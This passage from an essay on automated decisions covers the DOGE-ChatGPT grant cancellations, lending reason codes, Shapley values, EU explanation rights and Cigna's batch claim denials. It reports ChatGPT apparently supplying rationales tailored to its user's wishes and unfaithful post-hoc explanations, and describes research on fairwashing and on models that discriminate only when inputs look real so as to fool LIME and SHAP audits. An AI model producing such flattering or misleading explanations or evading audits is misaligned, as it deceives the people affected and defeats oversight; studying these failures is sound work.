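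In court, the government's lawyers also said the cancellations were meant to reward merit, end preferential treatment and cut waste. They offered these reasons under rational-basis review, the most lenient test of whether the government has treated people unequally. The test helps a party that offers its reasons late, because a court applying it generally asks whether some legitimate purpose *could* support the government's action, not whether that purpose was the real one. McMahon held that the test didn't apply to sorting by race, religion or sex, and that the government would have failed it anyway. She also found no evidence that merit or preferential treatment had played any meaningful role, and DOGE had not compared the merits of any two projects.

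### "It's your decision"

The letters went out in the name of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. DOGE staff drafted them, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from email addresses outside the agency. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

On 31 March Fox urged McDonald to hurry, writing that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no pressure from the White House, and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald replied on 1 April, asking Fox to spare any project whose own "DEI Rationale" showed no connection with DEI. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request.

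After the lawsuit began, McDonald said under oath that he "was the final decider". This would have helped the government a great deal, because Congress had given authority over the grants to the NEH's chair and none to DOGE, and the government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE only gave advice.

McMahon didn't believe him. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf", and thought it telling that he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others had not. His inability to explain this is suggestive but not conclusive, since people forget their reasons, and a committee can reach a decision without its members sharing a reason. The email is much better evidence, because McDonald wrote it at the time, when he had no lawsuit to defend.

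McMahon did not discuss ratification, the idea that McDonald could have made the decision the NEH's own by approving it. The facts give it little support, because McDonald objected to some of the cancellations and didn't know how DOGE had arrived at its reasons. If he had known everything and approved the whole list, that might have answered the complaint that the wrong people decided, but it would not have made their reasons lawful.

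### From 27 documents to about 3,700 more

The government at first produced only 27 documents, all from the NEH, as the record of its decision. The documents didn't show who had selected the grants, how they had done it or what they had looked at, and none mentioned ChatGPT.

In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to search further, including in DOGE's files, relying on the *Chenery* rule against defending a decision with new reasons. A court can hardly apply that rule if the agency withholds the documents that show its grounds. The government produced about 3,700 more documents in January. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government withheld another 96 as privileged, and McMahon ordered it to hand those over too.

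The new documents changed the case. In July 2025, McMahon thought the plaintiffs, who had not yet seen the documents, were likely to win on free speech but not on their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. By May 2026 she thought the second claim was as clear as the first. The plaintiffs also added a third claim, that the government had discriminated by race, religion and sex, which drew on Fox's keyword list and ChatGPT's rationales.

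Some evidence was permanently lost. McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had used the messaging app Signal for official business. According to Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McDonald set his messages to delete themselves within days and said he wanted his communications to be "protected". McMahon criticized this but imposed no penalty, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them.

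The spreadsheets survived, and they gave the plaintiffs a written reason for each of ChatGPT's answers, because Fox had asked for a brief explanation every time. Two people skimming more than a thousand descriptions themselves would probably have left only ticks.

### Whose reasons were they?

The government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to the constant excuse of the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, that the devil made her do it. She held that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, decided what would count against a grant and then adopted the answers "wholesale". Fox described the answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name any grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

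McMahon held that once the government had used ChatGPT's classifications in an official decision, they were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". This goes further than the Air Canada case, in which nobody suggested that the chatbot's reasons were the airline's.

It also differs from ratification, which comes after the act and doesn't carry over the agent's motives. DOGE used ChatGPT's answers to choose which grants to cancel, so they were part of the decision from the start.

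On this approach, an organization can't avoid responsibility for a machine's reasons by not reading them. If Fox had studied each rationale and agreed with it, it would have been his reason in the ordinary way. He apparently didn't study them, but McMahon still held the government to them because Fox had copied them out and DOGE had acted on them. Fox could have disowned a rationale only by rejecting it and keeping the grant.

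McMahon's comparison with lawyers is less convincing. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs that cite cases invented by AI, and she pointed out that any of them could have said "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT". But those lawyers are at fault for not checking the cases, whatever they believed about them. The comparison is a good argument for holding the government liable for ChatGPT's mistakes, but it doesn't show that the government cancelled the Boston Pops grant for the reason ChatGPT gave.

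Nobody at DOGE seems to have thought about the Boston Pops. Fox and Cavanaugh had a general rule to cancel anything related to DEI, and ChatGPT applied it. The lender's staff also set a general rule, but a credit cut-off is normally lawful, while McMahon held that DOGE's rule was unlawful. The rule was probably enough by itself for the free speech claim. The government admitted cancelling grants because of their perceived relation to DEI, and Fox had typed the test into ChatGPT in plain words.

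ChatGPT was often wrong, but that made no difference, because a mistaken belief about someone can still be the reason for punishing them. McMahon cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson*, a 2016 Supreme Court case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly thought he was campaigning for a candidate for mayor. In *Heffernan*, though, the superiors held the mistaken belief themselves. For the Boston Pops there may have been only a cell in a spreadsheet, which becomes something the government thought only through McMahon's idea of adoption.

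ChatGPT's answers mattered more to the claim about race, religion and sex, because they often mentioned these and Fox's question did not. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed with ChatGPT when asked about this under oath, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race". He said this months after the cancellations, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in April 2025, but it made the rationale much harder for the government to disown. He also said he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT's idea of DEI from discriminating by race.

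Unlike Derek Mobley, the plaintiffs here didn't need facts suggesting that anyone wanted to discriminate. When the government explicitly sorts by race, it has to meet a very demanding test whatever its motive, and McMahon held that the keyword list and the rationales explicitly sorted by race. If Fox had used a tool that returned only a score, the government would have had no sentences about race to adopt.

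### Why did ChatGPT say yes?

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that its user wanted grounds for calling grants DEI, and so supplied them. She based this on the poor quality of the rationales and on what courts have learned about AI tools making things up, not on any test of ChatGPT.

The wording of the question may be enough to explain why ChatGPT answered yes. Almost any project in the humanities relates "at all" to diversity, equity or inclusion if nobody defines those words. McMahon made this point too. ChatGPT also sometimes answered no, which might not have happened if its answers were tailored to what Fox wanted. It said no to a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss books about war, on the ground that it "focuses on veterans", but yes to a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans.

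McMahon concluded that the difference between those two grants was ethnicity. That is very plausible, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. A better test would be to delete "Chinese American" from the second description and ask ChatGPT again several times.

Her two readings of the rationales are in some tension. She wrote that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had classified a grant as DEI "solely" because it involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. That assumes the rationale is a faithful explanation, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the answer. But if ChatGPT was making up reasons to satisfy Fox, its rationales are a poor guide to what produced its answers.

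Fox's instructions add to the doubt, because he told ChatGPT to put yes or no first and the explanation second. A language model writes its text in order, so unless ChatGPT had worked through the question beforehand, its answer was fixed before it had written any reason. Researchers who have tested such explanations have often found that they don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

This may not matter much for the government's responsibility. When someone acts on a false report, the report is still their reason for acting. Similarly, a rationale could become the government's reason even if it misdescribed what had happened inside ChatGPT. It remains uncertain whether Fox acted on the explanations at all, or only on the word "yes".

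### The grounds of the ruling and the appeal

McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because the government had penalized a viewpoint and a perceived association with the Biden administration. They also violated the equal protection guarantee that courts find in the Fifth Amendment. Finally, Congress had not authorized DOGE to select or cancel the grants.

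McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that cast doubt on whether ordinary federal trial courts can hear such claims about grants, and the Authors Guild's side conceded that the orders seemed to rule out its claim. So the bar on new reasons helped bring out the evidence in December, but it was not one of the grounds on which the plaintiffs won. McMahon also did not hold that an agency may never use AI to help it decide.

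The government has to withdraw the letters and may not cancel the same grants again on the same or similar grounds. It doesn't have to pay the money immediately. The NEH can still act against a particular grant for a lawful reason specific to it, but someone will have to look at that grant first.

The government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, on 6 July 2026, in case No. 26-1829. In August, McMahon ordered that 2.5 percent of the grant money be set aside for possible legal fees. The plaintiffs' lawyers had asked for 15 percent. Late that month, Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing, with no decision on the appeal.

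Similar disputes have reached other appeals courts, where the judges' reactions have been mixed. In October the government argued to the First Circuit that Harvard's claim to its cancelled research grants rests on contracts, so only the Court of Federal Claims can hear it. The judges were sceptical, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). The government made the same argument in the NEH case and lost. But Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* describes Seventh Circuit judges questioning whether cuts to an Illinois nonprofit's education grants were viewpoint discrimination.

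Neither court's view would bind the Second Circuit. It could also uphold McMahon's judgment on the sole ground that DOGE had no authority over the grants, which depends on emails and testimony about who was in charge. The judges then wouldn't have to decide whether ChatGPT's reasons were the government's.

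## Reasons for refusing credit when a model decides

The letters that cancelled the humanities grants gave recipients almost nothing specific to dispute. An American lender that refused a loan with a letter that vague would break the law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender that turns someone down to state its reasons or explain how to get them. Congress added this duty in 1976 so that applicants could detect discrimination, correct a lender's mistakes and learn how to improve their credit.

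Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender can't just cite internal policies or tell applicants that their score was too low, even though, on Peter French's account of corporations, a score below the cut-off was its reason for refusing the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, also publishes an official commentary. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". They must therefore be operative reasons, and the manager who blamed unstable income would have violated this requirement.

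The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgment. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the score used the same facts. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the loan after a further review, the lender must give reasons from both the score and the review.

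A lender must name the principal factors behind a refusal, but it does not have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal factor, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

### What became of the CFPB's guidance

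In May 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in its Circular 2022-03. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, even if the cause is that nobody understands the model.

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that a lender breaks the law if its model relied on a reason missing from the CFPB's sample checklist and the lender just ticks the closest box. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be enough, even if the lender considered profession because it believed this indicated future income. That belief is the lender's justification for using the factor, but the applicant is entitled to know the factor itself. A lender that cuts a customer's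 credit limit because of the shops they use probably can't just write "purchasing history" either. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission accused a lender of limiting credit for customers who spent money at pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the same day the CFPB withdrew 65 other documents. Its acting director, Russell Vought, explained in the Federal Register (2025) that the CFPB was cutting back enforcement and would issue guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance easier. He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

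Lenders' duty to give reasons did not change when Circular 2023-03 was withdrawn. According to the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*, circulars never imposed legal requirements on lenders, and much of Circular 2023-03 repeated rules that are still in force, such as the ban on ticking the closest box, which comes from an appendix to Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

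A trade-press column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), suggests that the CFPB has since reversed its position. It reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03, on complex algorithms, on 5 May 2026. But the circular did not appear in the CFPB's *Recent updates* at the start of December, and the CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page lists new rules from 22 April and 1 May 2026 but nothing from 5 May. These absences don't prove that the circular doesn't exist, but the column's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, which the CFPB had withdrawn a year earlier. It would be odd for an agency to reissue withdrawn guidance without announcing it. A lender would be wiser to rely on the regulation, which requires accurate reasons whether or not the circular exists.

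The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but apparently not its rules on notices explaining why credit was refused. The CFPB's summary and *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, both describe changes to three other subjects. The regulation's commentary still requires lenders to name the factors they actually considered or scored.

One of the April changes does affect automated lending. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not allow disparate impact claims, the kind that Derek Mobley is pursuing under employment law. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that a lender still breaks the Act by deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, and that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow disparate impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and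 four plaintiffs have challenged it in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

If the rule survives, applicants will depend more on the notice, because they will have to prove what the lender intended, and for that they need to know which factors it used. The danger of proxies remains, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending.

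### Two accurate answers

A model may use hundreds of inputs, but according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. To choose the reasons, the lender usually compares the applicant with other people, finds the factors on which the applicant lost the most points, and turns these into standard phrases called reason codes.

Suppose a lender uses this formula:

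score = 100 − 0.5 × card utilization (%) − 2 × recent inquiries

Card utilization is the share of a person's available card credit that they are using. An inquiry is a check on their credit file, usually because they have applied for credit. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant has a utilization of 60% and 10 recent inquiries. The applicant loses 30 points for utilization and 20 for inquiries, and is refused with a score of 50.

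When the lender developed the score, the applicants it approved averaged 20% utilization and 4 inquiries. Compared with them, this applicant lost 20 points through utilization (0.5 × 40) and 12 through inquiries (2 × 6), so the principal reason for the refusal is high utilization. The lender could also compare the applicant with everyone who applied in the past year, who averaged 50% utilization and 2 inquiries. In that comparison, the applicant lost 5 points through utilization (0.5 × 10) and 16 through inquiries (2 × 8), so the principal reason is too many inquiries.

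The commentary allows a comparison with all applicants, and it allows the lender to calculate averages while developing or using the system. Its other method uses only applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, so it is narrower than a comparison with everyone the lender approved. The approved applicants in the example average 82, well above 60. The commentary's two methods can also give different results, as they would if applicants who only just passed averaged 44% and 8 inquiries.

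| Comparison group | Average utilization | Average inquiries | Average score | Points lost through utilization | Points lost through inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 20% | 4 | 82 | 20 | 12 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 44% | 8 | 62 | 8 | 4 |
| All applicants | 50% | 2 | 71 | 5 | 16 |

Every row of the table is accurate. The lender scored both factors, the applicant lost points on both, and each row accounts exactly for the gap between the group's average score and 50. An honest lender with only two factors would name both, but when there are two hundred, the choice of comparison group can determine which four the applicant hears about, and so whether they pay down a card or stop applying for new ones.

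This problem differs from the manager's because utilization and inquiries were both operative reasons. The inputs the model used were settled when it produced the score, but which of them was the *principal* reason depends on a comparison that a lender can choose after the applicant has complained.

### When factors interact

Each factor in the formula subtracts a fixed number of points regardless of the other, so it's easy to tell how much each one lowered the score. In many machine-learning models, a factor's effect depends on the other factors. Suppose the lender subtracts another 10 points from anyone with both utilization above 50% and more than 5 inquiries. The applicant now scores 40, which is 42 points below the approved group's average, and it isn't obvious which factor to attribute the extra 10 points to.

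A common answer comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide what a team earns among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the members could have joined one at a time.

We can do the same with the applicant's data, replacing the approved group's averages with the applicant's figures one at a time. If utilization goes in first, it lowers the score by 20 points, and inquiries then lower it by 22, because they also trigger the penalty. If inquiries go in first, they lower it by 12, and utilization then lowers it by 30. Averaged over the two orders, utilization accounts for 25 points and inquiries for 17. These are their Shapley values, and they add up to the full gap of 42. The equal split of the penalty is a reasonable convention of the method, not something the lender discovered about its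 model.

With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to try, so software usually estimates the values or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Its user still has to supply the comparison group. Under the original formula, the Shapley values are the figures in the table, so they change with the comparison group.

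Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva constructed small models in which an input that is irrelevant to a decision gets a larger Shapley value than one that matters. In 2025, with Olivier Létoffé, they proposed a new definition that avoids the known cases, but a lender using it would still have to choose whom to compare the applicant with.

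### The lender chooses and the applicant can't tell

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) examine tools that explain a single decision after it has been made. Some, such as SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input influenced the result. Others look for a change that would have reversed it, such as an income €10,000 higher. For a complex model, these tools allow many different explanations of the same decision, and Bordt and colleagues argue that it matters who chooses among them. Engineers who use SHAP to debug their own model want the most informative explanation, whereas a bank that has refused a loan wants one that the applicant can't use against it. They conclude that the bank can make this choice in a "subtle, undetectable way".

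The table shows that a lender can do this with little dishonesty. Suppose the lender knows that inquiries are more common in one neighbourhood and would rather not discuss them. It can compare applicants with the approved group and list utilization as the first reason. An applicant who checks will find that the utilization figure is right, that the model used it and that it lowered their score. Even an inspector with full access to the model would find no error, and the commentary more or less allows the lender's choice of comparison.

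Computer scientists have also shown how a less scrupulous organization could hide a model's discrimination. In 2019 Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues took models that discriminated and searched for simple sets of rules that gave nearly the same outputs but looked fair. They called this "fairwashing" and described the result as a rationalization. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to fool the explanation tools LIME and some versions of SHAP. These tools test a model on many altered copies of a person's data, which often look artificial. Slack's team built a model that discriminated by race when the data looked real and used an innocent factor when it looked artificial, so the tools attributed its decisions to the innocent factor.

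These experiments show that such deception is possible, not that lenders practise it. The evidence about lenders suggests carelessness. In early 2025, according to Compliance Cohort's *CFPB Releases Winter 2025 Edition of Supervisory Highlights*, CFPB examiners reported that car-loan companies using machine-learning scores had not checked whether their methods picked the right reasons, and told them to test those methods. But such a test has to define which reasons are right, and where two accepted methods disagree, a lender can pass by choosing the definition that suits it.

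Bordt and colleagues don't think that testing explanations would help much, because an inspector can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An inspector with enough access to do more would do better to test the decisions directly. In lending, this could mean changing an applicant's postcode and running the model again, or comparing refusal rates between groups. Such tests seem a good way to find discrimination, but they are less useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do about their own refusal. If the CFPB's April rule stands, a difference in refusal rates will also no longer be enough for a claim under the Act.

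### Simpler models and fixed comparisons

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, raise a different objection to after-the-fact explanations. People want an explanation to guide what they do next, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and help them judge whether anyone deserves blame. Babic and Cohen argue that the usual tools often fail at all three because the explanations aren't unique and may not match what produced the decision. They call the tools "insincere-by-design". The phrase suits LIME, which fits a simple model around one case and describes that model. It could also suit a language model's account of its own answer. It is less accurate for Shapley values, which are calculated from the outputs of the model that made the decision, and it doesn't suit reason codes for a formula like the lender's at all.

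Babic and Cohen prefer interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree or a sum of points. They accept that these models may be less accurate in some fields, including parts of medicine. In credit, the loss of accuracy may be small. In a 2018 competition on home-loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, a team led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin entered an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the black-box models the team had tried.

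Even with an interpretable model, the lender has to choose a comparison. The lender's formula has only two terms, and it still produced two different principal reasons. But an interpretable model can make the choice harmless if the lender shares the formula. An applicant who can see the 30 points and the 20 can work out that they would have passed with a utilization of 40%, or with 5 inquiries, so they don't need the lender to say which factor was the principal one. Lenders may resist sharing the formula because competitors could copy it and applicants could try to game it.

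The other reply is to fix the comparison in advance. A regulator could require every lender to use the same kind of comparison group, or a lender could write down its method before refusing anyone and keep to it. Applicants who only just passed seem the best choice, because comparing the refused applicant with them comes closest to showing what kept that person from getting the loan. A comparison with all applicants shows what was unusual about someone, which is less useful if the aim is to help them improve their credit.

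Fixing the group would stop a lender from picking a convenient reason each time someone complained, and it would leave a record made at the time. Even so, if a lender split recent inquiries into five overlapping measures that each lowered the score by 4 points, all five might be left off the list of reasons, although together they lowered it by 20. A lender could also choose its fixed method to keep an embarrassing factor out of every notice, but it would then treat all its applicants the same way, which would give an examiner a much better chance of noticing.

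### Explanations in European law

European law relies mainly on rights that a person has to invoke. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and her credit score was good. She tried to find out what had happened, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union as C-203/22.

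The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that this includes "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen). As in the American commentary, the word "actually" means that a plausible account of how an agency might have assessed someone is not enough. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

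Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a right to an explanation, which did not require Dun & Bradstreet to publish its algorithm. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, the proceedings take place behind closed doors. The Court did not think a complex formula would count as an explanation, since most people couldn't follow it. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

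For the applicant who scored 50, that might mean "you would have passed with a utilization of 40%". This answer needs no comparison group, which is an advantage over reason codes. But the applicant would also have passed with 5 inquiries, or with a utilization of 50% and 7 inquiries, so the lender still has some choice about what to tell them.

The Austrian customer had a right to an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, not from the operator that turned her away. American law requires the lender to give the reasons. A lender that buys a credit score can't meet this duty just by passing on the list of factors that lowered the score.

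Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the American approach, because it gives people a right against the deployer. If a deployer relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies even when an employee makes the final decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Bordt and colleagues found no general duty to explain in the draft of the Act they studied, which did not include this right.

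It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, and in 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for such systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move. On that reading, the right already exists. But the article that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no system until December 2027. Until a court rules on this, borrowers can rely more safely on their right under the GDPR, though a lender may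 be able to avoid it by having an employee genuinely reconsider each score.

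## Insurance denials signed in bulk: the Cigna case

A lender's model can refuse a loan without anyone's signature, but many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Each of these denials therefore carries a doctor's name, and that doctor seems the obvious person to ask for the reason.

In autumn 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a blood test for vitamin D because of persistent bone pain. The insurer Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill and wrote that the test was not "medically necessary". Cheryl Dopke, one of the medical directors Cigna employs to review claims, signed the letter. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that Dopke had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

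### From a list to a signature

ProPublica described a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. Software checks each incoming claim against this list. If the procedure and diagnosis don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, who denies it in a batch with an electronic signature. Former employees said the directors don't see patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

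According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time.

Cigna was motivated partly by the cost of denying claims. Denying a claim after the usual review by a nurse and a medical director can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests without review. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, for which it was then paying every claim, to the PxDx list. A company presentation estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test.

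### Cigna's account

Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the system existed to pay for routine screenings faster. When patients sued, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and asked the court to dismiss the case. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and said it used the process for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments.

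Each side set out its case in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna says that its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approve a denial only if they agree with it. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but doesn't offer another. The patients call the directors' sign-off "superficial rubber-stamping".

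Most programmers would call software that checks codes against a list a very simple algorithm. But nothing in either side's description suggests a trained model. This helps Cigna because people wrote the list, so there may be a medical reason on file for every entry.

### What the judge decided

Six patients brought the case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) cites ProPublica for the figures of 300,000 denials and 1.2 seconds, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

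On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Drozd therefore did not decide whether Cigna's doctors sign denials without looking.

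Drozd made one factual finding, which favoured Cigna. One of Cigna's medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, so he found that PxDx had not processed these three patients' claims and that the three could not sue over its use.

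All six patients lost their claim for the benefits themselves because they had not identified any plan terms that entitled them to payment. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy under which her kind of ultrasound scan can be medically necessary. Drozd held that a coverage policy is a guideline for processing claims, not the plan itself. He allowed the patients to amend their complaint, but they chose not to.

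The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. The patients allege that their plans promised a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because medical directors use PxDx. Drozd held that the promise can't mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". If the allegations are true, Cigna broke its fiduciary duty to follow the plans' terms and act in their members' interests. Three patients, Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, could pursue this claim.

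The fiduciary claim depended on the promise. If the plans had told members that software would compare two codes and deny any mismatch, pressing the button might have been enough. It still would not have satisfied a California statute that lets only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional deny a request as medically unnecessary. Dababneh and Abbas could also sue on that ground, but Rentsch was too late. Drozd reasoned that a doctor who spends an average of 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients allege, can't even oversee the software.

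By August 2026 Dababneh and Rentsch were the only named plaintiffs left. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and that lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The two sides asked Drozd to give the patients until 29 October to apply to represent everyone in their position, and to allow written arguments on this until March 2027. Under the existing schedule, the trial was set for 30 November 2027. No court had yet decided what the medical directors looked at before they signed.

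### Does a signature supply a reason?

Suppose the patients' allegations are true, and a director signs a batch of 50 denials, including one for a vitamin D test. The actual reason for that denial is that the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list for the test. Cigna says it bases its coverage policies on published medical research, so whoever wrote the list may have had a good reason for leaving the diagnosis off. This puts Cigna in a better position than the lender whose model relied on the age of an account, because Cigna can truthfully tell the patient that it doesn't pay for this test with this diagnosis, and perhaps also why.

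But that reason applies to everyone with the same diagnosis. A doctor's signature under the words "not medically necessary" suggests that the doctor considered this patient's test and judged it unnecessary. A director who signed without looking made no such judgment. If the patient complains, the director can open the file and make one, but that judgment will be new, like the manager's view about unstable income.

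The best argument for signing in batches is that a doctor who has thought hard about a policy could apply one decision to every claim that raises the same question. The average time per claim would then be misleading. However, the doctor has to know that the claims are alike. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender.

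The directors' authority to decide also doesn't settle whether they did. The acting chairman whose typed signature appeared on the letters cancelling humanities grants had the authority too, and a judge still found that other people had made the decision. How often Cigna's directors refused to sign would be better evidence. If they regularly sent claims back for payment, they were deciding something. Very few refusals could mean either that they were rubber-stamping the denials or that the list was very accurate.

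### Reasons the insurer kept to itself

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most health plans that private employers provide. When such a plan denies a claim, it must give the member "the specific reasons for such denial" in language the member can understand, and offer a "full and fair review". Regulations also require the notice to cite the plan provisions behind the decision and explain what further information the member would need to supply.

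In *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston*, Judge Paez (2022) explained what happens when an insurer changes its reasons in court. Vicki Collier sold insurance until pain in her neck, shoulders and back made it hard to type or sit for long. Lincoln twice denied her claim for disability benefits, telling her the medical evidence did not show that she met the plan's definition of disability. After she sued, Lincoln argued for the first time that she wasn't credible and had no objective evidence of her condition. The trial judge agreed with Lincoln.

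The Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that a court can't uphold a denial for a reason the insurer did not give the member while handling the claim, because the member had no chance to respond. This is close to the *Chenery* rule for government agencies, although Lincoln is a private company.

Lincoln may have doubted Collier all along. Both doctors who assessed her for Lincoln had questioned her account of her pain, but Lincoln left their doubts out of its final letter. Under *Collier*, a court must disregard even the reason an insurer actually acted on if the insurer kept it from the member. The English court took a similar view in *Ermakov*, where a housing official said his new reason had been the real one from the start.

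A member who wins on this point doesn't automatically get paid. Judge Paez declined to award Collier her benefits and sent the case back to the trial judge, who had to review the denial again using only the reasons Lincoln had given Collier.

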